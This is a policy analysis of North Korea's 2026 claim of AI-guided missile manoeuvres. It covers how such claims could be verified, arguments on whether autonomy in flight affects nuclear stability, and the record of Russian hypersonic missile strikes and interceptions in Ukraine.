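Kim Yo-jong said that the missile could change its path at low altitude and that North Korea had introduced AI into it, according to The Korea Times' *NK leader's sister says intermediate-range strategic missile was launched during firing drill* (2026). She added that there was therefore "no way to avoid this attack". Many news reports combined the two claims and said that AI had changed the missile's path. But in the longer Korean account, *北 김여정 "오늘 동해상 전략무기 발사훈련⋯한·일 탐지 제한"* (김, 2026), she only listed the two features side by side, as reminders of earlier North Korean announcements. She did not say what the AI did. It could have steered the missile, processed an image or helped to plan the flight beforehand.

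The other technical detail suggests that the flight is planned before launch. North Korea's Missile Administration told Kim Jong Un that it could set at least four flight modes "according to a purpose and target". If crews choose a mode before launch, the missile may be following one of several stored patterns. A learned program could still fly the chosen pattern, or engineers could have used one to design the patterns, but offering four modes does not require machine learning.

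North Korea had made a similar claim in May 2026, when it tested cruise missiles that it said used AI-assisted guidance, according to Yi (2026, *North Korea's diversifying missile arsenal complicates South's defense*). Researchers in Nanjing had published their simulations of learned evasion four years earlier, so the general idea was also available to North Korean engineers.

### The missing 300 kilometres

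North Korea said the missile hit a target about 1,000 kilometres away. South Korea measured a flight of more than 700 kilometres, and Japan about 680. Kim Yo-jong said the difference between these two figures and the missile's actual flight showed that the neighbours had lost track of it. Российская газета's *Нет способа избежать удара* (2026) reported that she found the numbers "interesting".

Her explanation is physically possible. She said the missile flew a "wave-like" path, descending, pulling up and continuing. If radar operators lost it during the first descent and extended that curve down to the sea, they would calculate too short a range. She said the same thing had already happened four times.

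The curve of the Earth could cause operators to lose track of the missile at about the right distance. A radar at sea level cannot detect an object 700 kilometres away unless it is at least 30 to 40 kilometres up, depending on how much the atmosphere bends the beam. A missile flying lower than that would disappear from radar while still in the air. Kim Yo-jong dismissed curvature as a poor excuse that her country's enemies always give, but this explanation would support her claim about the range. It would also make the result less impressive, since any missile that flies low and far enough will drop below the horizon.

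The similarity of the South Korean and Japanese figures does not prove that the missile landed after about 700 kilometres. The figures would also agree if both countries had tracked the same first descent and extrapolated from it in the same way. The two countries may not have reached their figures independently either, because South Korea shares intelligence about launches with Japan and the United States.

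South Korea's defence ministry said that its forces had detected and tracked the missile immediately after launch. That addresses the suggestion that the launch surprised them, but not the claim that they later lost the missile. The ministry also said that the weapon was "well within the detection and interception capabilities" of South Korean and American defences. Nobody fired an interceptor, so this was an estimate, and the ministry gave no calculation to support it. Defences that could reach the missile on this flight might do worse if it approached a defended target from another direction. Still, an official South Korean assessment based on tracking data deserves more weight than Kim Yo-jong's statement that no defence could work.

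North Korea published coordinates for the missile's impact point. Hong Min of the Korea Institute for National Unification told AFP, in a report carried by New Vision, that they were precise to about 30 centimetres and showed confidence. That precision reflects only how many decimal places officials chose to publish, so checking whether the missile landed there would require an independent observation, perhaps from a satellite or a nearby ship. An impact at that spot would confirm the claimed range and suggest good accuracy, but it would not reveal what kind of software was on board.

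Outside analysts have taken the missile more seriously than the AI. In *How North Korea's newest 'hypersonic' missile could foil adversary defenses*, Panda (2026) wrote that the launch was apparently the country's most significant unveiling of a strategic weapon since an intercontinental missile in 2025, and thought it might add another manoeuvring weapon to the arsenal. Hong Sung-pyo, of the Korea Institute for Military Affairs in Seoul, said it was too early to judge the missile's real potential and that North Korean missile technology still lagged behind the leading powers'. He added that using AI in ballistic missiles and drones was not unusual in itself, according to Népszava's *Hiperszonikus rakétával kísérletezett Észak-Korea, a mesterséges intelligenciát is bevetették* (2026).

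Antipov (2026) wrote in *ИИ добрался до баллистических ракет. Пока верить приходится Пхеньяну*, an article for a Russian security site, that the claimed autonomy looked formidable but the main technical question remained unanswered. Three weeks after the launch, Yi still described North Korea's claims about its missiles as unverified.

### How outsiders could check a claim of AI guidance

Radar operators measure a missile's position over time. From a good track, analysts can calculate its speed and how sharply it turned, but they cannot determine which guidance program produced the turn, because very different programs can produce the same one.

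A missile's left turn halfway through its flight would look the same on radar whether engineers had scripted it in advance, a conventional guidance program had calculated it on board to correct for wind, or a learned program had produced it in response to the same wind.

More flights would help to show whether the missile is following a script. If it always turns at the same point despite different winds, it is probably following stored instructions. If the turn changes with the conditions, the program is probably responding to them, but conventional programs do this too, so the variation would not be evidence of learning. Regular behaviour would not rule out learning either, because a learned program whose parameters engineers have fixed gives the same command whenever it receives the same readings. A state could also make a simple missile look adaptable by storing several scripts, and North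 Korea's four modes may be an example of this.

| Evidence | What analysts could learn | What they still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Track of one flight | Where and how sharply the missile turned | Why it turned |
| Tracks of many similar flights | Whether the turns follow a fixed script | Whether engineers wrote or trained a responsive program |
| Flights in which the target moves after launch | Whether the missile can respond to the change | What kind of program responded |
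| Onboard recordings of sensor readings and commands | How the commands depended on the readings | In many cases, whether that relationship was learned |
| The guidance computer and its software | Whether it contains a trained network | How reliable the network is |
| Training records, software and flight results together | What the program learned and how it performed | How it would do against an enemy's new tactics |

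Even a vehicle's owner has to work to establish what it did in flight. *Hyper-X Mach 10 Trajectory Reconstruction* describes how NASA engineers reconstructed an experimental aircraft's Mach 10 flight by adding up measurements from its onboard accelerometers and gyroscopes and then correcting the result. Foreign governments do not have such recordings for a North Korean missile unless they intercept its radio transmissions, which North Korea could encrypt. Data on motion alone would only give analysts a more accurate track, so they would also need recordings of the commands the missile's computer gave and the readings it received.

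Public tests of learned software on aircraft show that a developer can disclose much more without giving away the program. An AI program flew the X-62A test jet through 27 intercepts against a training aircraft over eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor, according to Air Data News' *Lockheed demonstrates AI controlled fighter intercepts using live sensor data*. The figures came from Lockheed Martin, which has a commercial interest in the result, but the Air Force's Test Pilot School took part, so people outside the company could see which program was flying the aircraft and what information it received.

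North Korea could offer a similar demonstration without releasing its code. It could let foreign observers change the target after launch, or compare conventional and AI guidance by flying the same type of missile with each under similar conditions. It has little reason to do so, because a test that confirmed the claim might also reveal weaknesses that adversaries could exploit.

### Why a state might make the claim anyway

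Kim Jong Un said after the launch that North Korea must keep making its enemies recognise the "reliability and fatality" of its strategic weapons. A claim of AI guidance serves this purpose even if it is false, because opponents cannot disprove it and cautious planners may spend money preparing for it. If it is true, opponents learn that their defences may be less effective. A reputation for automated weapons may also help a state bargain. At home, the announcement presents the country as technologically advanced, and Kim told his officials that no other country could match the missile's technology for at least several years.

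Exaggeration also has drawbacks. Euronews' *North Korea fires intermediate-range missile, claiming evasive flight and AI features* (2026) noted that South Korea has often accused the North of overstating what its weapons can do, so each unverified announcement may persuade fewer people. Exaggeration can also give opponents a reason to build more weapons. South Korea flew its first glide vehicle five days after the North's launch, but its engineers must have prepared that test long before.

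Democratic governments and their contractors also benefit from talking about AI. The subject brought Sandia students, university partners and more than $40 million in later funding. But Sandia also published the obstacles it faced and named some of the software it had handed over, so readers can compare its ambitions with its results. Russia has offered no comparable record for Burevestnik, and reports that the missile can update its own route still rest on informal remarks.

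## Arguments about whether autonomy in flight makes nuclear war more likely

Opponents cannot inspect the guidance software they have to plan against, and there is no record of how such software affects a nuclear crisis. Claims about its dangers therefore depend mostly on reasoning about strategic stability. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction*, which opens a collection of essays on new military technology, define strategic stability as a condition in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to use nuclear weapons during a conflict. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from the same collection, finds logical arguments on both sides and too little evidence to choose between them.

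Wilson (2021) interviewed specialists on hypersonic missiles and found that their strategic aims towards Russia and China explained their positions better than technical disagreements did. An expert who wants the United States to be able to destroy Chinese missile launchers, for example, may welcome accuracy that another considers dangerous.

Most arguments about whether autonomy in flight makes nuclear war more likely were first made about fast, maneuverable missiles. Applying them to autonomy also requires checking whether letting software choose the path or the target changes that risk.

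### Misreading a weapon in flight

The argument about misreading has three premises and a conclusion:

- Leaders under attack judge an enemy's intentions partly by where its weapons are heading and what warheads they carry.
- If a weapon picks its own path, leaders cannot tell where it will land, and they may not know what it carries.
- Leaders who are unsure and short of time tend to assume the worst.
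- A weapon that picks its own path is therefore more likely to turn a limited attack into a nuclear war.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Johnson imagines that China's early-warning system detects a hypersonic weapon launched from the United States, and Chinese leaders cannot tell where it is headed or whether its warhead is nuclear. Johnson writes that better sensors might reassure them that their own forces would survive, but that earlier detection could also make the ambiguity worse.

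*Is It a Nuke?* (Acton, 2020), the most detailed account of warhead ambiguity, distinguishes between mistaking a conventional weapon for a nuclear one (a false positive) and the reverse (a false negative). In 1962 the Soviet Union shipped about eighty coastal defence cruise missiles to Cuba, and nuclear warheads for them. American intelligence spotted the missiles but judged them to be conventional, so US invasion planners seriously underestimated the island's defences. In 2017 the United States flew B-1B bombers near the Korean Peninsula as a show of conventional force. The bombers could no longer carry nuclear weapons, but North Korea called one of the exercises a "nuclear bomb dropping drill".

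Both mistakes happened before a launch, and Acton found hardly any such mistakes after one. The closest case was in 1995, when Russia briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American Trident missile, and experts still disagree about how much that incident mattered. They also disagree about how a leader would respond. Optimists think Russia would have no reason to answer a small conventional attack with nuclear weapons, even if it thought the attack was nuclear, because its own deterrent would survive. Pessimists think Russia might mistake the small attack for the start of a large one.

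The Carnegie Endowment (2014), where Acton works, noted that gliders do not fly like ballistic missiles, which tends to make it clearer whether their warheads are nuclear or conventional. This helps with American gliders, which are all conventional, but not with Chinese ones that might carry either type of warhead. The same analysis warned that unpredictable destinations would make every escalation risk worse, partly because nobody could track a glider after its rocket burned out. Tracy and Wright's later calculations undercut the claim about tracking for countries with modern warning satellites.

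Kuhn (2024), in *No Quick Solutions*, replies that uncertainty about a missile's warhead and target is not new. Crews can swap nuclear and conventional warheads on China's DF-26 ballistic missile in the field, and Russia's Iskander-M can also carry either type. In 1986 the US Air Force secretly fitted conventional warheads to some of its nuclear cruise missiles. Cruise missiles have been able to follow winding routes since the 1980s, which makes it hard for defenders to tell where they are going. Kuhn adds that these missiles, though slower than glide vehicles, are very hard to detect and may give leaders less time to respond than people assume. The Congressional Research Service's *Conventional Prompt Global Strike and Long-Range Ballistic Missiles* (2013) also recorded earlier concerns in Congress about warhead ambiguity.

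Kuhn thinks the greater danger lies in how the United States plans to fight. He expects that in a war with China, American forces would attack hundreds or even thousands of targets on the mainland, most of them with ordinary cruise missiles. Such a campaign would almost certainly damage parts of China's nuclear forces, intentionally or not. Chinese leaders would then have to judge the purpose of the whole campaign, and the flight path of a single missile would hardly affect their judgment.

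Kuhn is right about the history, but Acton's cases show that a long-standing danger can still be serious. His point about campaigns is also weaker for the first hour of a war, or for a single strike meant as a warning, when leaders would have no wider campaign to interpret.

Autonomy adds very little to the defender's uncertainty, because a turn programmed before launch and one chosen in flight look the same on radar and are equally hard to predict. It has a larger effect on how much the attacker knows about the missile's route. Lee (2022), in *Technology Acquisition and Arms Control*, gives the example of an American hypersonic strike on terrorists in northern Pakistan. Three nuclear powers would detect the missile, she writes, without knowing whether it was aimed at them or what it carried. American officials could call them and explain the route if they knew it. If software might change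 the route, the officials could promise less, although planners could still exclude certain areas from it.

### Pressure to strike first

Some of the danger might begin long before a launch, if countries came to believe that gliders could hunt down mobile nuclear missiles:

- A country whose nuclear weapons would survive an attack can afford to wait in a crisis.
- Several countries protect their land-based missiles by moving the launchers around.
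- A weapon that could find a launcher on arrival would weaken this protection.
- Both sides would then have a reason to fire early, one to destroy the launchers and the other to use its missiles before losing them.

SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, applies this reasoning to conventional weapons, expecting autonomy in surveillance, targeting and missile guidance to strengthen those that can already threaten nuclear forces. Trinkunas and Lin describe a further temptation to attack with only conventional weapons, because the attacker might expect the other side to hesitate before replying with nuclear ones. A country that feared such an attack might adopt launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. It might also give field commanders authority to use nuclear weapons.

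American planners have had reason to consider such attacks. Acton's list of missions proposed for long-range conventional strike weapons includes preventing North Korea, or a future nuclear-armed Iran, from using its nuclear arsenal.

Hudson Institute's *Hypersonic Weapons Could Tilt War in Favor of Russia, China* makes a version of the argument that does not involve AI. It predicts that if neither side's defences work, each will try to strike first, and that the speed of the weapons will encourage launch on warning. It also points out that similar fears in the Cold War gave way to a belief that nuclear deterrence could be stable.

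Horowitz explains that mobile launchers are difficult to destroy because the attacker has to find all of them at about the same time, pass their positions to the strike forces, launch, and wait for the weapons to arrive, while the launchers keep moving. A launcher driving at 50 kilometres an hour could be 17 kilometres away after 20 minutes. If it could leave the road and go in any direction, it might be anywhere in an area of about 870 square kilometres, roughly the size of Berlin. A glider that searched on arrival would have only seconds to cover that area.

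A disarming attack has to destroy nearly every launcher, which is much harder than destroying most of them. The illustrative figures below show the chance that an attacker would destroy every launcher.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Country with 10 launchers | Country with 60 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 90% | 55% |

This is one reason SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to stay fairly secure in the near term, while small ones may become more vulnerable. It names India, Pakistan and North Korea as countries with smaller forces. It also thinks fear of advanced American conventional weapons is probably one cause of China's nuclear build-up. Krause (2025) found that hypersonic weapons do not significantly improve Russia's ability to strike nuclear forces.

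The table assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently of the others. But weapons running the same program would share its weaknesses, so a decoy that fooled one would probably fool many. The attacker could not be sure of finding such a weakness in peacetime, and a cautious leader would treat that uncertainty as a strong reason not to attack.

But leaders are not always cautious. Horowitz describes a pattern in which people first trust a new technology too much, then too little, and finally about as much as it deserves. A leader who trusted the software too much might order an attack on launchers it could not find. The defender might overestimate the software too, and fire early. Johnson argues that the belief that a disarming attack was feasible would be destabilising, even if nobody had planned one and the weapons could not carry it out.

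Autonomy matters more to this argument than to the one about misreading. A fast missile gives a launcher less time to get away, but if its coordinates are fixed, it will still miss a launcher that has moved. Either a person with a radio link or a program on board has to supply a new aim point. First, satellites, drones and intelligence analysts have to locate the launcher to within a few kilometres, and AI may help more with this search than with the last seconds of flight. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than areas such as planning and intelligence analysis.

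A Ukrainian attack in June 2025 tested part of the argument. Ukraine used 117 drones, trained with AI, against airfields across Russia, including bases for nuclear-capable bombers (SIPRI, 2026). Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But aircraft parked on known airfields are much easier to find than mobile launchers, and Russia still had its missiles and submarines. A country that depended on a few dozen mobile missiles might react very differently to losing some of them.

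### Confidence in retaliation

Those who argue that autonomy in flight makes nuclear war less likely start from the same fear of a disarming attack. A country that doubts it could retaliate may plan to launch in haste or let a machine take part in the decision. Warheads that can evade defences make retaliation more certain, because even if only a few survived the attack, they would reach their targets. Better evasion should therefore let leaders wait longer and rely less on automation in deciding whether to launch.

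Lee applies this reasoning to Russia's Avangard, which she thinks may increase stability by assuring Moscow that it could retaliate despite American missile defences. She reaches the opposite conclusion about short-range hypersonic weapons, because they help a country disable a neighbour's defences quickly and seize territory before anyone can respond, giving an advantage to the side that moves first.

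Horowitz makes a broader claim that supports the argument. He expects countries confident in their ability to retaliate to take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces, and thinks vulnerable ones, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation. He calls this an empirical question for the years ahead.

The Soviet Perimeter system shows what a country might do when it lacks confidence in its ability to retaliate. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) reports that if the system is switched on and its sensors detect a nuclear attack, it reportedly waits a set time for a signal from senior commanders. If none arrives, it bypasses the normal chain of command and gives a fairly junior officer the authority to launch. Soviet leaders could in theory take more time over a warning, because someone would retaliate even if they were dead,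 but the system also increased the chance that an accident would lead to nuclear war.

Some American analysts have proposed that the United States build a system like Russia's Perimeter, partly in response to hypersonic weapons and AI. Depp and Scharre reject the idea and recommend strengthening the forces that would have to retaliate. The proposal exposes a weakness in the stabilising argument, because a glider that reassures its owner can also frighten its opponent. Russia might feel less need for Perimeter with Avangard in service, but some Americans facing Avangard want a similar system.

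Secure retaliation might also make smaller wars more likely. According to the usual reading of a theory that Glenn Snyder published in 1965, nuclear-armed countries can deter each other from nuclear war and still fight at lower levels. *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* criticises that reading. If the usual reading is right, a glider that prevented a nuclear first strike might do nothing to prevent a conventional war that could turn nuclear.

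Autonomy supports this argument only if it gets more warheads past defences than speed and pre-programmed manoeuvres would. A program that could react to an unexpected interceptor might get more through, but it would have to work the first time against a defence it had not encountered before. A country that mainly fears losing its launchers on the ground would still gain more from hiding them or building more.

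### The race with Golden Dome

The stabilising argument assumes that defences will not catch up, but the United States is trying to improve its own. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new missile shield, which he later named Golden Dome. The United States had previously designed its homeland defences mainly to stop small attacks by countries such as North Korea. Trump's order also covers attacks by major powers, lists hypersonic missiles among the threats, and calls for interceptors in space.

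Critics of the stabilising argument expect each side's progress to spur the other. Lee describes a cycle in which one country develops a weapon, another finds a defence, and the first builds a more expensive weapon to evade it. Like Tracy and Wright, she traces the Russian and Chinese programmes partly to American missile defences. If gliders now help to justify Golden Dome, and Golden Dome leads Russia and China to build more evasive gliders or more warheads, the confidence that evasion provides may not last.

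A shield also strengthens the first-strike argument. Even one that could not stop a full Russian or Chinese attack would be alarming, because it might stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. White uses the name "integrated comprehensive layered defeat" for a combination of hypersonic strike weapons and defences against them. He presents this as a way to protect the country, but a Chinese planner could see it as a way to destroy most of China's launchers and intercept missiles fired from the rest.

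Who wins the race depends partly on cost. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* gives an example in which another nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. If AI made the defender's research and production much cheaper, the advantage could shift to the defender. Gliders cost far more than the missile in this example. Lee cites estimates of about $106 million for each US Army hypersonic missile and $90 million for each Navy one, against little more than $1 million for a cruise missile. At those prices, it might be cheaper to overwhelm a shield with ordinary warheads and decoys than to evade it with gliders.

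Learned guidance would change the arms race because a program, once developed, can be copied to a whole force at little extra cost, and because neither side can count the other's software improvements as it counts silos by satellite. Planners on both sides might therefore overestimate the other's progress. Interceptors can use learned software too, as Gaudet's simulations showed. Some of Golden Dome's space-based interceptors are supposed to hit missiles while their rockets are still burning and the glider is still attached, so better guidance during the glide or dive would not protect the glider from them.

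### When software chooses the target

Another argument is that a weapon that selects its target on arrival could widen a war against the wishes of the government that fired it. Leaders who want to keep a war limited have to choose what their forces destroy. Such a weapon may destroy something that no leader chose, and the other side may think the strike was deliberate. Johnson takes this argument furthest, warning that in an extreme case commanders might lose control of how a war starts, develops and ends.

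Depp and Scharre distinguish nuclear missiles from nuclear-armed drones in a way that limits the argument. Launching a nuclear missile is already a decision to carry out a nuclear strike, whatever happens in flight. But leaders may send a nuclear-armed drone on patrol only to signal resolve or to have it in position for later, and it could go astray before anyone had decided to attack. In 2017, US Army operators lost contact with a small drone in southern Arizona, and it flew more than 600 miles to Denver. Gliders are like missiles in that the decision to attack comes at launch, and only the choice of target can come later.

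How much choice the software has over the target depends on its instructions. A glider that only corrects its path to fixed coordinates, as Pershing II did, decides nothing that a political leader would care about. If the instruction is to hit any launcher of a certain type within a certain area, people have chosen the category and left the choice of individual target to the software.

China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Acton writes that China appears to keep nuclear and conventional missiles in separate brigades, but that the areas where they deploy may overlap. Suppose an American commander wants to destroy a conventional launcher. Intelligence officers might identify its brigade from its base, movements or radio traffic, and the commander could leave a nearby nuclear launcher alone. A glider arriving overhead would detect two similar vehicles and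 might attack the wrong one, since even perfect image recognition could not determine which warhead each one carried.

A person might make the same mistake. Most of the debate about confusion before launch has concerned this case, in which the United States attacks Chinese missiles it wrongly believes are conventional. Horowitz adds that tired, angry or poorly trained people make fatal errors, and that software might reduce them. Human approval also doesn't guarantee control. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq with operators in charge, and Depp and Scharre conclude that the operators did not fully understand the automated system they were supervising.

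Horowitz also expects military caution to limit the danger, because armed forces want weapons that work and dislike giving up control, especially over weapons that can cause mass destruction. This argument is persuasive for nuclear weapons aimed at fixed sites, where letting software choose the target offers little benefit. It is less persuasive for conventional weapons aimed at moving launchers, where the military benefit comes from letting software choose. Johnson thinks competition between major powers could overcome commanders' reluctance.

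This problem arises in full when a weapon selects its own targets, even if the weapon is a slow drone. Speed and manoeuvre alone do not create it, since a very fast glider with fixed coordinates will not switch to a different launcher. Using a glider to select targets makes the problem worse, mainly because it leaves no time for anyone to check the selection.

### Too late to react

The lack of time also limits the effect of terminal autonomy on the country under attack:

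- Leaders can respond to an incoming weapon only if they have time to learn what it is doing, make a decision and send an order.
- The terminal phase is too short for all of this.
- What the weapon does in that phase can therefore affect nuclear decisions only through beliefs that leaders formed before launch, or through how they interpret the impact afterwards.

The timetable that Fetter and colleagues calculated supports this, because an American president's last chance to order a launch comes before the terminal phase begins. Acton's work on warheads also supports it. Once a weapon is in the air, he writes, leaders have a few minutes and essentially two choices, to do nothing or to launch a nuclear response. Before launch, uncertainty about a weapon might last for weeks, and leaders have many less drastic options. They are more likely to use one because it is less drastic, and the other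 side may then respond. In 1973, for example, the United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was moving nuclear warheads to Egypt. The mistake helped prompt an American nuclear alert, which may have prompted a Soviet one.

By the timing argument, leaders would have no time to act on a misread maneuver during the final dive, but they might during the glide. A glider that changed course 15 minutes before impact might still alarm an American or Russian leader. Lee expects hypersonic weapons to leave leaders at most a quarter of the decision time they have now. In Fetter and colleagues' timetable, leaders lose that much time only if they wait for radar to confirm the attack. According to Acton, only Russia and the United States can launch nuclear weapons before an incoming attack lands, though China may be moving in that direction. In Lee's example of a strike on Pakistan, neither India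 nor Pakistan could fire before the missile hit, whatever path it took.

First-strike pressure fits the timing argument well, because it builds before anyone launches. A country that believes gliders can find its missiles may disperse them, delegate authority or build more warheads years before a war. A separate SIPRI report warned that military AI could harm relations between nuclear powers even before anyone had developed or deployed it for nuclear purposes. Confidence in retaliation also has to exist before a launch, because a warhead that evades an interceptor in its last seconds does so too late to keep a leader from firing in panic. In both cases, leaders act on what they believe about the software, so even an unverified claim such as North Korea's can matter.

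Loss of control has its main effect after impact, when the victim has to judge whether the strike was intended. Suppose a glider sent against a conventional launcher destroys a nuclear one ten kilometres away. The wreckage would not show whether a commander or a program had chosen the target. The attacker could say the weapon had selected the wrong target, which would be easier to believe if everyone knew such weapons selected their own targets. But a government that had attacked the nuclear launcher on purpose could give the same excuse, so the victim would have good reason to doubt it.

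The timing argument fails in a few situations. If gliders arrive in several waves, leaders can learn from the first impacts before the last weapons land. Burevestnik could stay in the air for days, which would give leaders time to react to a strange change of course. An automated system that launched nuclear weapons as soon as a glider turned towards the capital could respond within seconds, so even the final dive might start a war. No country is known to have built such a system, but the possibility gives governments another reason to let only humans decide to fire.

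The table shows which kind of autonomy each argument concerns, whether that autonomy would raise or lower the risk of nuclear war, and which assumptions the argument depends on.

| Argument | Type of autonomy | Effect on risk | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | Choosing a route during the glide | Small increase | Leaders would respond before impact, and the attacker could have explained a fixed route |
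| First-strike pressure | Finding mobile launchers on arrival | Increase, especially for countries with small arsenals | Surveillance can locate most launchers in time, or leaders believe it can |
| Confidence in retaliation | Evading interceptors | Decrease | Enough weapons survive on the ground, and defences do not catch up |
| Race with defences | Evading interceptors | Increase over several years | Rivals respond with better shields or more warheads |
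| Loss of control, fixed target | Correcting the final approach | Little change | People chose the right coordinates |
| Loss of control, selected target | Choosing among objects on arrival | Increase | Nuclear and conventional weapons are close together and look alike |
| Timing | Any choice in the final descent | Little effect until after impact | The flight is short, and no machine can order a nuclear response |

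## Missile use in the war in Ukraine

Since 2022, Russia has fired fast missiles at Ukraine that could carry nuclear warheads, and no country has responded with nuclear weapons. The war is the closest thing to a real-world test of the argument that a country could misread such a launch and respond with nuclear weapons. But it is weak evidence against that argument, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Russia told Washington in advance about at least one of the most alarming launches.

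### Three missiles, none of them a glider

The Kinzhal, the Tsirkon (also spelled Zircon) and the Oreshnik all exceed Mach 5, but none is a glide vehicle in the strict sense.

The Kinzhal is an air-launched version of Russia's Iskander-M, a ground-launched ballistic missile, and can fly about 500 kilometres after release. Tracy, in *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use*, groups it with boost-glide missiles but notes that others call it "aeroballistic" because it may produce less lift and manoeuvre less than they do. Warren (2025), in *Russian Novel Nuclear Weapons and War-Fighting Capabilities*, writes that it relies on speed alone to get past defences. The Tsirkon is a cruise missile.

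The Oreshnik is an intermediate-range ballistic missile that releases six warheads, each of which can scatter six smaller projectiles. US estimates of its range run from 3,500 to 5,470 kilometres, enough to reach most European capitals from Russia. The missile probably derives from the RS-26, a discontinued missile that Russia once planned to use as the rocket for its Avangard glider. *Oreshnik*, a profile by the Washington research institute CSIS, finds no evidence that the newer missile can carry a glider.

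| Missile | First reported use in Ukraine | Russian claims | Record against Ukrainian defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinzhal | March 2022 | Precise and impervious to missile defences | About a quarter of interception attempts succeeded by late 2024 |
| Tsirkon | February 2024 | Mach 9, range over 1,000 km | Ukraine reportedly stopped just over a third of those fired by the end of 2024 |
| Oreshnik | November 2024 | Mach 10, impossible to intercept | All three confirmed strikes reached Ukraine |

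### The record of interceptions

In 2020 General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, told the Senate that there was "no defense against hypersonic". On 4 May 2023 an American-made Patriot battery shot down a Kinzhal over Kyiv. Tracy writes that Ukraine intercepted a volley of six later that month. Warren counts five interceptions out of six in the first engagements and says the sixth missile damaged a Patriot battery. The early interceptions used a version of the Patriot interceptor from the late 1990s.

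Both writers think the missiles' loss of speed during descent helps explain the interceptions, as Wright and Tracy's calculations for slower gliders would suggest. Warren is more doubtful about Ukrainian claims to have intercepted the Tsirkon.

The Kinzhal and Tsirkon percentages are hard to compare because the first is a share of attempted interceptions and the second is a share of all the missiles Russia fired. Results also depend on where the few Patriot batteries are. In August 2023 a Patriot battery stopped one of three Kinzhals aimed at the Kyiv area, but another strike killed a child in western Ukraine, beyond the reach of any Patriot.

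A missile does not need to be new to get through air defences. On one night in mid-October 2026 (18–19 October), Russia fired 16 ballistic missiles and Ukraine failed to stop any of them, according to OSNT.IN's *Russia-Ukraine War, Week 43* (2026). Ukraine was receiving only 12 Patriot interceptors a month from the United States, and American missile warnings had lapsed for about a week. Basmat (2026) reported in *Russia launched over 100 ballistic missiles against Kyiv in past two weeks* that, by the end of the month, Russia had fired more than 100 ballistic missiles at Kyiv in two weeks. A defence with too few interceptors may do badly against any of these weapons, whatever guidance they use.

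### The first Oreshnik strike

On 19 November 2024, Ukraine fired six American ATACMS ballistic missiles at a target inside Russia, and soon afterwards it also used British Storm Shadow cruise missiles. On the morning of 21 November, Russia launched an Oreshnik missile from its Kapustin Yar test range at an arms plant in Dnipro, about 800 kilometres away.

Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that Moscow sent Washington an "automatic notification" 30 minutes before launching the missile at Dnipro, according to Meduza's *Russia pre-notified Washington about missile strike on Dnipro* (2024). The flight reportedly took 15 minutes, so by his account the United States knew about the missile 45 minutes before it landed. The Pentagon confirmed that the notice came through nuclear risk reduction channels, but said only that it arrived "briefly before the launch". The United States also briefed Ukraine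 and other allies, according to Semafor's *Russia informed US of ballistic missile attack on Ukraine, US official confirms* (2024). Public accounts do not make clear whether the Russian message specified the target or the type of warhead.

Ukraine misidentified the Oreshnik missile. In an address that day, *Today It Was a New Russian Missile* (President of Ukraine, 2024), Volodymyr Zelensky said that its speed and altitude matched those of an intercontinental ballistic missile, a type that Russia keeps for nuclear warheads. The Pentagon identified it as an experimental intermediate-range missile. Janes reported that Pentagon spokesperson Sabrina Singh attributed the difference to the two types' similar flight paths and high trajectories. At the speed Russia claimed, a missile would cover 800 kilometres in about five minutes. The actual flight took three times as long, which suggests that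 Russia sent the Oreshnik on an unusually high arc. That would have made it look more like an intercontinental missile.

That is close to the mistake the misreading argument describes, but it was harmless because Zelensky spoke after the warheads had landed without a nuclear explosion. Ukrainian authorities later said that the warheads had contained no explosives. A nuclear-armed country that made the same mistake while the missile was still climbing would have faced a much harder decision.

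Western governments responded calmly. Singh said the United States had not adjusted its nuclear posture and would keep sending Ukraine weapons, according to Interfax's *U.S. pre-notified by Russia of Oreshnik missile launch*. Michigan Public (2024) reported an American assessment that Russia might be trying to intimidate Ukraine and its supporters but that the missile would not be "a game changer". It also reported that Zelensky called the strike Russia's second step towards escalation that year. A NATO spokesperson said the missile would neither change the course of the war nor deter the allies from supporting Ukraine.

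On the evening of the strike, Putin (2024), in *Statement by the President of the Russian Federation*, said that the payload was non-nuclear and that the launch was a response to the Western missiles. He also claimed the right to attack military facilities in countries that let Ukraine use their weapons against Russia, and promised to warn civilians before future strikes. Starchak (2024), in *Russia’s Hypersonic Missile Attack on Ukraine Was an Attempt at Blackmail*, argues that the strike had little military value and that its real purpose was to intimidate Europeans. If he is right, the notice to Washington served that purpose too, because the strike could not work as a threat if it was mistaken for a nuclear attack.

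### Later strikes

In December 2024 a US official said that Russia might fire another Oreshnik within days (Madhani 2024, *Pentagon holds news briefing as U.S. warns Russia may use new missile*). The second confirmed strike came more than a year later.

| Date | Place | Russia's stated reason | Warning beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2024 | Dnipro | Ukrainian attacks with American and British missiles | Russia notified the United States |
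| 8–9 January 2026 | Lviv region | An alleged drone attack on a residence of President Putin | Zelensky and the US embassy issued public warnings; analysts disagree about Russian notice |
| 24 May 2026 | Bila Tserkva, south of Kyiv | A drone strike on a college in Russian-occupied Starobilsk | Zelensky and the US embassy issued public warnings |

The January strike was a harder test than the first, because the missile flew about 1,450 kilometres towards a region that borders Poland, a NATO member. Russia fired it alongside 242 drones, 22 cruise missiles and 13 other ballistic missiles, according to *Russia’s Oreshnik Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile Used In Large-Scale Attack On Ukraine* (Newdick, 2026). One Russian analyst told Newdick that it was unclear whether Moscow had notified Washington, while others thought it had. However, Long War Journal (2026) reported that Zelensky and the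 US embassy had warned of an attack hours earlier.

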